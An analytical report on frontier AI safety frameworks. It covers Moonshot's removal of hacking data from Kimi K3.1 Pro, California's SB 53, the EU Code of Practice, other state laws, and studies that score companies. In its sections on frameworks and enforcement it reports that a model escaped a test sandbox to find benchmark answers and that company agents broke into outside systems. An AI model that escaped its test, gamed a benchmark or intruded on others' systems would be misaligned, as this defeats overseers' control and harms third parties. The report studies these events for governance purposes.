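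Most of the testing stays private. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had published safety results that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had those results available by launch. Nine releases in more than five years is very few, though the count probably makes things look somewhat worse than they are. Companies often release one model in many sizes and versions, and a single thorough evaluation might cover most of the danger in a whole family.

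### How Moonshot trimmed a model's hacking skills

Among companies that do not seem to have published a framework, Moonshot has the best-documented precaution, which concerns its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is Kimi K3, released in July 2026, with much more training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. As Moonshot scaled up this training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

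*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general data from a middle stage of training and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both from the model it planned to give away and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test. The model receives the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a compiled copy, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to take control of the program, with defences against such attacks switched on. Moonshot tested both the model it released and a version trained with the removed data left in, so the difference in their scores should mostly come from the missing data. The results are below, along with scores on the Cyber Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

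| Model | Moonshot's hacking test | Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 41% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% | No score |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 57% (a version labelled 1017) |

The first column comes from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and the second from Franzen (2026), *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

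The precaution worked to some extent, doubling the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. But without the removals, the extra training would have raised the score 57.2 points above Kimi K3's, and the removals reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, is still far better at hacking than K3 was. Skill at hacking seems to come largely from skill at programming, so a company probably cannot remove much more of it this way without making the model worse at the work customers want.

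AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated goal was to avoid giving away a model that would push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is more modest than making the model harmless, and whether Moonshot met it depends on which frontier it meant. Constantin took it to mean the limits of what freely available models can do. On that reading, the removals were just enough by Moonshot's own test, because they moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. They were not enough by the Cyber Index, where K3.1 Pro scored seven points higher than DeepSeek's model.

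If the frontier includes closed models, the goal is much easier to meet. According to Maier, Moonshot maintains that closed models released three or more months earlier are still ahead of K3.1 Pro. But developers of closed models can refuse requests and ban customers, so an equally capable open model is more dangerous. The goal also sets no upper limit on capability. If closed models keep improving, Moonshot can give away a model that is better at hacking every few months and still say that it trailed the frontier. xAI used the same reasoning for Grok 4.20.

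Moonshot also defended the release by arguing that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review, and that such abilities should spread gradually. Defenders do benefit, perhaps most of all small companies that cannot afford expensive closed models. But defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated. This race between patching and attack matters most for recently disclosed flaws, which Moonshot's test used.

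It is hard to tell how much of the precaution was Moonshot's own idea. In mid-October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that look for software flaws. Moonshot must have begun filtering its data before then, but it may have expected similar rules. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts thought Beijing might soon change its rules.

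CAISI tested K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in developing a working attack. K3 scored 32% and beat GLM-5.2. Attention from foreign governments may have given Moonshot another reason to be careful with its next model.

### What open weights change

A company that keeps its model weights private can correct a mistake. When Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, it still controlled every copy of its models. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on Hugging Face at the start of November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It can't take them back or see what people do with copies on their own machines.

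For a developer that releases its models' weights, several usual parts of a framework lose most of their purpose after release. Guarding weights that anyone can download is pointless, and customer checks and misuse monitoring protect only the company's own service. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that users can often easily remove an open model's safeguards. Safety then depends almost entirely on the tests before release and on whether someone is willing to act on the results. An open developer's framework could be shorter than Anthropic's, but its evaluations would have to be at least as good.

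Data filtering suits open models better than refusal training does, because a user cannot simply switch it off. But a user with enough computing power could undo it by training K3.1 Pro on the kind of security exercises that Moonshot left out. Because the model has nearly three trillion parameters, this would be expensive for an ordinary criminal, though easy for a state. Most attackers would not do this, since the released model already solves four out of five tasks.

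Moonshot keeps some legal control over its models. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3's licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, and large users to display Moonshot's branding. These terms protect Moonshot's revenue, and a hacker would ignore them.

Open developers also have limited time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute called the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". OpenAI released Astra in early September 2026, so if the estimate holds, someone could publish the weights of a model with comparable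 hacking skills between January and April 2027. Chinese companies are the most likely to do so, and none has said publicly what it would do with such a model.

### What a document would have added

Moonshot's precaution is good evidence that a company can do serious safety work without a framework. Moonshot noticed a dangerous ability, found its source, accepted a weaker product and published a comparison with and without the precaution. Several companies with frameworks have published less. SpaceXAI, for example, judged Grok 4.6 against thresholds it did not disclose, while Moonshot gave numbers that outsiders can dispute. Someone who judged the two companies only by their framework documents would wrongly rank SpaceXAI higher on disclosure.

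But nothing obliges Moonshot to do it again. It could leave the security data in its next model, and outsiders might never notice unless it ran and published the same comparison. People know that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and that Naver stopped mentioning loss of control because both companies had published the earlier text. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue for explicit limits on risk because these give outsiders a reference point for spotting weaker standards.

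The precaution also covered only the danger Moonshot chose to write about. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment in August and went online to find a benchmark's answers. OpenAI had a comparable incident in July and stopped some of its training for two weeks. Removing hacking data does little to stop a model from breaking out of a test to cheat, or to reduce the risk from biological weapons. Moonshot has no public policy on either danger, so nobody can check whether it responds as promised.

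Unwritten safety practices may suit a small company that is still learning what works. Moonshot could respond to a new danger within weeks, without revising a policy or explaining itself to a regulator. A long framework copied from Anthropic might have made things worse if the few people who understood the hacking results had spent the autumn writing reports about dangers they could not measure.

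A one-page policy would have avoided most of that. Moonshot could have named its hacking test, the score above which it would keep the weights private, and the person who decides. Because it already releases models in two steps, it could also have promised to wait for outside test results before releasing the weights. K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's service from 23 October, and Artificial Analysis had published the model's hacking scores more than a week before the weights came out. Mistral left about three weeks between previewing Mistral Large 4 and making it available to download. Either company could still have decided to withhold the weights in that time, but neither had published a score above which it would do so.

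## California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice: copying required by law

Several developers signed the Seoul commitments, published nothing and faced no penalty. California and the EU have since turned parts of those promises into law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. They can show compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, whose requirements for a framework are much more detailed than SB 53's. Companies that once copied their frameworks from Anthropic or METR may now copy from the law instead.

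### What each text asks for

SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, security for unreleased weights, and the risks from a company's internal use of its models. The company must describe its approach to each subject, but the law sets no minimum for how good that approach must be. A California State Assembly committee analysis said the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A company could cover outside assessors with one sentence saying that it hires them when it sees a need.

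The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is closer to a specification.

| Subject | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Describe how the company defines and assesses them | Measurable tiers for four named risks, including at least one tier the model has not reached |
| Going ahead | Describe how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin |
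| Testing | No standard | State-of-the-art elicitation by qualified teams |
| Outside testers | Describe how the company uses them | Required, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or the company searched early and found nobody qualified |
| Weight security | Describe the practices | Protect against insiders and against ten professionals with several months and €1 million |
| Forecasts | None | When the company expects to reach the next tier |
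| Readers | The public, with some redactions | The EU's AI Office in full; the public gets a summary where necessary |

The Code's drafters evidently borrowed too, since the attackers in their security goal closely match those in the third of RAND's five security levels, including the ten professionals and the budget of a million.

The Code also covers internal capacity in much more detail than SB 53 does. Evaluators should have relevant expertise, shown for example by a doctorate, a widely used test they developed, or three years' work in the field. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Companies also promise to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power.

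The Code names four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and xAI's June 2026 framework cover exactly these four. SB 53 does not mention manipulation, and OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in its main framework in 2025, so the Code is the likely source of that category. This is good evidence of coercive isomorphism, which here broadened the companies' documents.

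### Which developers the rules cover

SB 53 applies to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The developer has to publish a framework only if it is also "large", meaning that it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

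A smaller developer above the computing threshold has lighter duties. It must publish a short report with each model, covering details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to publish any test results. It must also report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignored most of these duties would risk little under this law, although a whistleblower could still sue it.

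The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of California's, and the EU has no revenue test. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Code, they warned hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ within a few years. They asked the European Commission to raise the threshold, add measures of capability, or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

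The Code relaxes some requirements for small and medium-sized enterprises and for "small mid-caps", which the EU defines as companies with fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets. They may write less detailed reports on their models, assign oversight to one board member instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. But they still have to write a framework, set measurable tiers and run proper tests. A company with two safety staff would have less paperwork but would still lack most of the people it needs to do this.

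The Code also makes exceptions for weaker models, whatever the size of the company. If a model scores no higher than an accepted reference model on light tests and creates no new danger, the company can skip outside evaluators. G42's framework has a similar exception, but the Code requires the company to know the reference model well, including its architecture and safeguards, which rules out most rivals' closed models.

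Another exception removes the security duties for any model less capable than one anyone can download. This is reasonable because a thief would simply download the better model. But each strong downloadable model from Moonshot or DeepSeek frees more companies from protecting their weights under the Code, and a model that is weaker overall might still be better at something dangerous.

### Placing xAI, Mistral, Cohere and Magic

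| Company | Above California's 10²⁶ operations? | Above $500 million in revenue? | Above the EU's 10²⁵ operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes, judging by its own statement | Yes, with SpaceX | Yes |
| Mistral | Very unlikely | Unclear | Probably, though not certainly with Mistral Large 4 |
| Cohere | Very unlikely | Probably not | Unclear |
| Magic | Very unlikely | Almost certainly not | Probably not, but perhaps close |

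xAI is the easy case. It declared in December 2025 that its framework complied with SB 53, so it evidently considers itself covered. Its affiliates' revenue counts, and SpaceX alone earns billions of dollars a year. Any model above California's threshold is also above the EU's, and xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter.

Mistral is fairly clearly below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By the usual estimate of 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, Mistral Large 4 would need about 340 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than nine times what Alibaba used for Qwen3. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but it would have to account for most of the computing to make up the difference. Mistral's revenue therefore doesn't yet affect its obligations under the California law.

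In the EU, Mistral Large 4 is a borderline case, but Mistral Large 2, from 2024, has probably crossed the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, so it is probably also too big to qualify for the relief for small companies.

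Cohere's Command A has 111 billion parameters and uses all of them for each token. It would pass the EU compute threshold if trained on about 15 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a large model in 2025, and California's at about 150 trillion. Cohere does not seem to have published how many tokens it used. It reported about $240 million in annual recurring revenue for 2025, about half of California's revenue limit. Cohere has signed the Code, but a company can do that without having a model above the EU threshold. If Command A is above that threshold, Cohere would have to assess all four risks named in the Code, including several it deliberately left out of its own framework.

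Magic has not published its computing total, but its costs allow a rough estimate. Its largest run with its current methods cost about $4 million. Suppose that it rents Nvidia's H100 chips for $2 an hour, and that each one performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations in that time. Then

($4,000,000 ÷ $2) × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about 28% of the EU threshold and about 3% of California's. Newer chips can do several times as much work per dollar, so Magic could be near the EU threshold. But the EU's rules for these models apply when a company puts a model on the EU market, and Magic had not released V5.

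Magic's case is a problem for both sets of rules. Both cover xAI, but probably neither covers Magic, even though Magic's V5 did about as well as xAI's Grok 4.6 on Magic's mathematics test. Computing power is easy to define in advance and used to be a fair guide to ability, but it becomes a poor guide when a company can make its training 24 times more efficient in two months.

In SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that this may require another law. They also required the state's Department of Technology to recommend any needed changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027. Until the law changes, Magic's main written obligation is its own 2024 policy, and nobody can fine it for breaking that policy.

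### Penalties and the case for vagueness

Under SB 53, a large developer can owe a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's attorney general can sue for that penalty. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €300 million. For a start-up with €50 million in turnover, the maximum would be €15 million, or 30% of turnover, although the Commission must keep its fines proportionate.

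A company violates SB 53 if it breaks its own framework, so every specific promise creates a legal risk, and a cautious lawyer would advise vaguer wording. Suppose one company promises to test its models every three months and another promises to test them "at appropriate intervals". If both lose their evaluators and skip the spring tests, only the first has clearly broken the law, even though its promise was better.

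xAI removed its two numerical limits six months after SB 53 took effect, which fits this prediction. But a million dollars is a trivial sum for SpaceX, so fear of the fine is a weak explanation by itself. xAI may have worried more about bad publicity.

As a partial remedy, SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. xAI deleted the only two numerical limits in its framework, which looks like a material change, but it seems to have ignored this requirement.

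Vagueness helps companies less in the EU, because the fines are for breaking the AI Act. A signatory that removed its numbers would still have promised measurable tiers, and the AI Office could object. The risk there is that a company may paraphrase the list of required contents, turning each item into a sentence beginning with "we", much as xAI did with the Code's list of research methods. Many of the duties also depend on what is "appropriate", so the AI Office needs people who can tell a real method from a restated requirement. Without them, it would have to judge documents by their headings. The chairs wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff for this reason, and wanted 200 staff for the Act as a whole.

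### Anthropic's second document

Anthropic handled the legal risk by using two documents. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it presented as its framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. The document covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI models and loss of control. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained a voluntary policy that could go further than the law or differ from it. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026.

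A company that keeps its voluntary policy separate from the document the law requires can set itself an ambitious goal in the policy without risking a fine whenever it falls short. The law therefore gives it less reason to delete the goal. xAI has only one document, so it cannot do this.

The disadvantage is that the boldest promises may end up in a voluntary policy that the law doesn't cover. Anthropic's pledge to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, was in such a policy. An outsider must also read both documents to learn which promises the attorney general could enforce.

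A court might not accept this separation, though. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". That describes the Responsible Scaling Policy quite well, so a court could decide that the voluntary document counts too, whatever Anthropic calls it. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and a voluntary policy could contain such statements.

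### How detailed a framework should be

California has not settled how much detail it wants. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists this among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. According to the report, SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and helps public bodies verify the companies' claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for better policy later.

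If that is the purpose, a framework without numbers, names or dates defeats it, because it contains almost nothing to verify. But a fixed test score goes out of date, as Magic's coding trigger did, and a full account of a company's defences would help thieves. The best compromise is probably to require detail on matters a company controls, such as who runs the tests, how often they run them and who can stop a release. These details stay current longer than benchmark scores and reveal more about whether the company can carry out its framework.

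Some of the report's contributors now have a stake in its subject. One author has moved to Anthropic and an adviser to OpenAI. Another author now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports.

### What a company cannot paraphrase

Defenders of these laws can reply that a framework is only one duty and that the others are much harder to copy. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. The developer must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, every three months by default. It must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who raises one.

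The Code requires still more evidence. A signatory's report on a model must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which a company can't supply unless it ran the evaluation. Each year, the company must also list the times it failed to follow its framework and explain why. It must keep much of its documentation for ten years. This work takes staff, and a manager who needs another evaluator can now cite a legal duty when asking for the money.

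This argument is plausible, but companies may hire the wrong people. A lawyer can assemble a report on time without knowing whether the testers got the model's best performance. Reports produced this way would be another case of means-ends decoupling. Companies publish so little about their safety staff that outsiders can't easily tell whether they have hired more evaluators since the laws took effect.

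The laws may also affect companies they don't cover. Brookings expects some start-ups to adopt the same practices because customers, investors and buyers will look for them. Those start-ups would have the usual reasons to copy another company's framework, and no regulator would check whether they followed it.

### What compliance costs

Public arguments about the cost of compliance include few figures. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that SB 53 could impose heavy compliance burdens and expose trade secrets. R Street promotes free markets and limited government, so it was likely to object. Brookings, which has taken money from large technology companies, thinks much of the law codifies what major developers already claim to do. If so, the extra cost should be modest for those that do what they claim. Law firms also publish many guides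 to these laws, and they earn more when clients find compliance difficult.

The Code's numbers allow a rough estimate of what the tests would cost. If three evaluators spend 20 business days on each of the four named risks, one full round takes 240 working days, or about a year of one person's work. At a generous $500,000 per person per year, that would cost about half a million dollars in pay, not counting computing, outside evaluators or laboratory trials.

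xAI would hardly notice that sum. For Magic, it would be about an eighth of the cost of its largest training run with its current methods, and the tests cost roughly the same however small the company is. This is a good reason to exempt small developers, as long as their models are also weak. The estimate also assumes that qualified evaluators are available, which a start-up cannot count on.

### New York and Illinois

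Other states have copied California's law. New York's governor signed an amended version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely tracking SB 53. The amended act has the same $500 million revenue test and takes effect in January 2027. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York also gave its financial regulator broad power to write rules. The regulator might therefore decide before California does how detailed a framework must be.

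Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, which California's does not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework and audit duties start in January 2028, and describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. An auditor with access to a company's records could discover that it skipped a test, which can't be learned from reading its framework.

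Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three states coordinated on purpose. Similar laws save companies from writing a different framework for each state, but they also repeat any mistake in the original. For example, all three states chose the same revenue test, so a small company with a very capable model can avoid the heaviest duties in each of them.

### Enforcement so far

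California's attorney general does not seem to have brought a public case under SB 53 in its first eleven months. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions, because the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". So far the accusations have come from a campaign group, the Midas Project. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the group's allegation that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. The group's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers came months later.

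SB 53's reporting rule failed to cover an obvious case, the July attack on Hugging Face. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

This is because the law's definition counts stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines with a high threshold for casualties or damage. Cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls can count only if they demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI also concluded that state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, which OpenAI disclosed anyway.

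The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law. Stricter rules would probably make the public safer, and would cost OpenAI's smaller rivals more relative to their size. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill around the start of December to slow AI development and manage its risks better.

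The EU may be the first to impose a penalty. Its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, after agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

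A case would depend heavily on the AI Act's exemption for research, because the incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers questioned in October whether the Act covers such tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code gives this argument some support, because its signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development, and to isolate models so that they can't escape. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, so a court could accept that the companies broke the Code's promises and still rule out a fine.

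In the EU, the duty to report incidents depends on how one reads a single definition, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

Both companies facing investigation had disclosed the break-ins themselves. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, which takes staff and good logs. A company that kept poor records and employed nobody to search them might have had the same kind of incident without noticing it, and so received no letter from EU regulators. To find such a company, a regulator would have to ask for its monitoring records before anything had visibly gone wrong.

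## Comparing the companies: does capacity explain the gaps?

Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for how many evaluators, security engineers and risk managers each AI company employs, so there is no direct way to test whether internal capacity explains what companies do. But three studies score companies on what they have written or disclosed, and sorting those scores by company size, wealth and closeness to the frontier rules out some simple explanations.

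### How the three studies scored companies

Stelling and colleagues, from SaferAI, scored only the text of the twelve frameworks. They sorted their 65 criteria into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment through safeguards and security, and governance. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance, another did the other three groups, and two more checked the scores for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than statements qualified with "may". Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A framework combining the best provisions would score 54%.

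These scores cover only documents, so they can understate or overstate how well a company behaves. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which then came third. The researchers disclose this and give their reasons for all 780 scores, but G42's result still deserves less trust than the others. The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's is for its May 2025 policy, which still included the pause pledge.

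The Future of Life Institute looked at conduct as well as documents in its summer 2026 index, which covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded the areas they knew best, using evidence collected up to 3 June, and each decided how much each indicator counted. The institute then averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and they are the five companies with the highest scores. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gave the reviewers more to credit and is itself one of the indicators. The index isn't fully independent of SaferAI's work, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the part on safety frameworks.

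*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the study of earlier voluntary commitments that Bengio and colleagues cite. Sixteen companies made eight promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as red-teaming, weight security and watermarking. The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13%, and the average was 53%.

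The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 44.6%. Apple signed alone in July 2024. Two extra months are unlikely to explain the 24-point gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. Inflection signed with the first group but scored only 37%, after losing most of its staff to Microsoft. Without Inflection, the first group's average rises to 74%. The loss of staff could explain Inflection's low score, but the company had also stopped building frontier models by then, which would explain it equally well.

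The companies scored worst on weight security. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because the average cannot exceed 21% when there are three indicators, eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. Meta, Nvidia and Cohere were among those that scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Meta also had less to protect, because it was giving away the weights of its main model.

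| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Same study, governance | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 80% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 83% | 2.28 |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 67% | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 77% (Google) | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 73% | – |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 67% | – |
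| xAI | 16% | 16% | – | 0.65 |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 50% | – |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 43% | – |

### The frontier five and the other seven

Stelling and colleagues call Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta the "frontier five" because these companies had the most capable models at the time. If being closer to the frontier leads to better safety policies, these five should score well above the other seven.

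| Part of the framework | Average of the frontier five | Average of the other seven | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 25.0% | 10.7% | 14.3 |
| Analysing risks | 23.6% | 12.0% | 11.6 |
| Safeguards and security | 26.2% | 16.7% | 9.5 |
| Governance | 25.4% | 20.3% | 5.1 |
| Overall | 24.8% | 15.0% | 9.8 |

The five score higher on every part, but the gap is smallest in governance, the part companies can most easily borrow from other industries.

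Twelve companies is a very small sample, so gaps between groups could arise by chance. Of the 792 possible groups of five, only 19 have an overall average at least as high as the frontier five's, so the overall gap is probably not due to chance alone. For governance, 212 groups, more than a quarter, do at least as well, so that gap could easily be chance.

The governance gap also depends entirely on Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta average 14.3% on governance, well below the average for the other seven companies. Excluding G42, because SaferAI had a part in its framework, lowers the average for the remaining six to 17.3%, which is still higher.

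A lack of staff is unlikely to explain Google DeepMind's governance score of 12%. The second version of its framework named three internal councils that might review its decisions. The third replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", and SaferAI marked it down. In an earlier round of the scoring, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025, Google DeepMind received 16% for governance and xAI received 23%. xAI later fell to 16%, and its score for naming who is responsible for each risk dropped from 75% to 25% after it stopped listing the areas. Governance scores are a poor measure of capacity because edits to a framework can lower them even if the company loses no staff.

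Resources seem to help companies write better frameworks, up to a point. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta average 18% overall, compared with 10% for Magic, Naver and Cohere. But G42 scored higher than any of the four large companies after getting help from two nonprofits, which suggests that good advice can close much of the gap in the written frameworks.

### What the scores miss at Amazon

Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta are a good test of whether general corporate capacity produces frontier safety, because all four are extremely rich and have had large security, legal and compliance departments for years. Their middling scores could mean that this experience doesn't carry over to frontier AI, or that the companies do more than they have written down.

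At Amazon both seem to be true. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and automated AI research. Stelling and colleagues gave it 74% for its security measures, the highest of the twelve companies. Amazon wrote best about what it already did for its cloud customers. It filled nearly three pages with details such as named encryption standards, and it uses mathematical proofs to check some protections. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had found the same pattern when Anthropic was still the only company with a scaling policy. Amazon's answers were particularly strong on the physical security of its data centres, but it scored 58% overall against Anthropic's 82%.

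Amazon's testing is better than its framework suggests. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with nearly 800 participants. A contractor, Nemesys Insights, ran it to measure how much the model helps people plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model gave a meaningful advantage in the radiological part, so Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring on that subject. For hacking, Amazon tested the model on realistic company networks, first alone, then with extra information, and finally with a person assisting.

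The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that none of their nine companies had run such a human trial on the flagship model in the index. Amazon, which isn't one of the nine, had run one. Stelling and colleagues scored only frameworks, and Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in 2024, so Amazon gets no credit for this work in any of the three studies.

Amazon employees wrote the report, and they leave out the design of the human study and the size of the radiological advantage, so outsiders can't judge how close the model came to the threshold. They write that external reviewers agree the model is safe to release. But METR's statement, which they print, covers only automated AI research, and METR relied mainly on results Amazon supplied.

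Krishna and colleagues also tend to present failure as good behaviour. The model often found a security flaw but could not turn it into a working attack, and they concluded that its abilities "naturally align with legitimate security education". A more sceptical tester would have asked whether better tools or more attempts would produce a working attack. Amazon did give METR information to help rule out severe under-elicitation, so it had at least considered the problem.

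Amazon did all this for Nova 2.0 Lite, a fairly weak model that solved only six of Cybench's 40 hacking challenges, even with guidance. Amazon had earlier published a similar report, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, on an older model. A company as large as Amazon can evidently afford serious testing even if it is behind the frontier.

### Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta

Microsoft's score is probably out of date, because Stelling and colleagues seem to have scored a text older than Microsoft's February 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*. Microsoft now tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation, works out which attack scenarios are most likely and most severe, and looks for new kinds of risk through open-ended red-teaming. These additions should considerably raise the 7% that Stelling and colleagues gave it for identifying risks.

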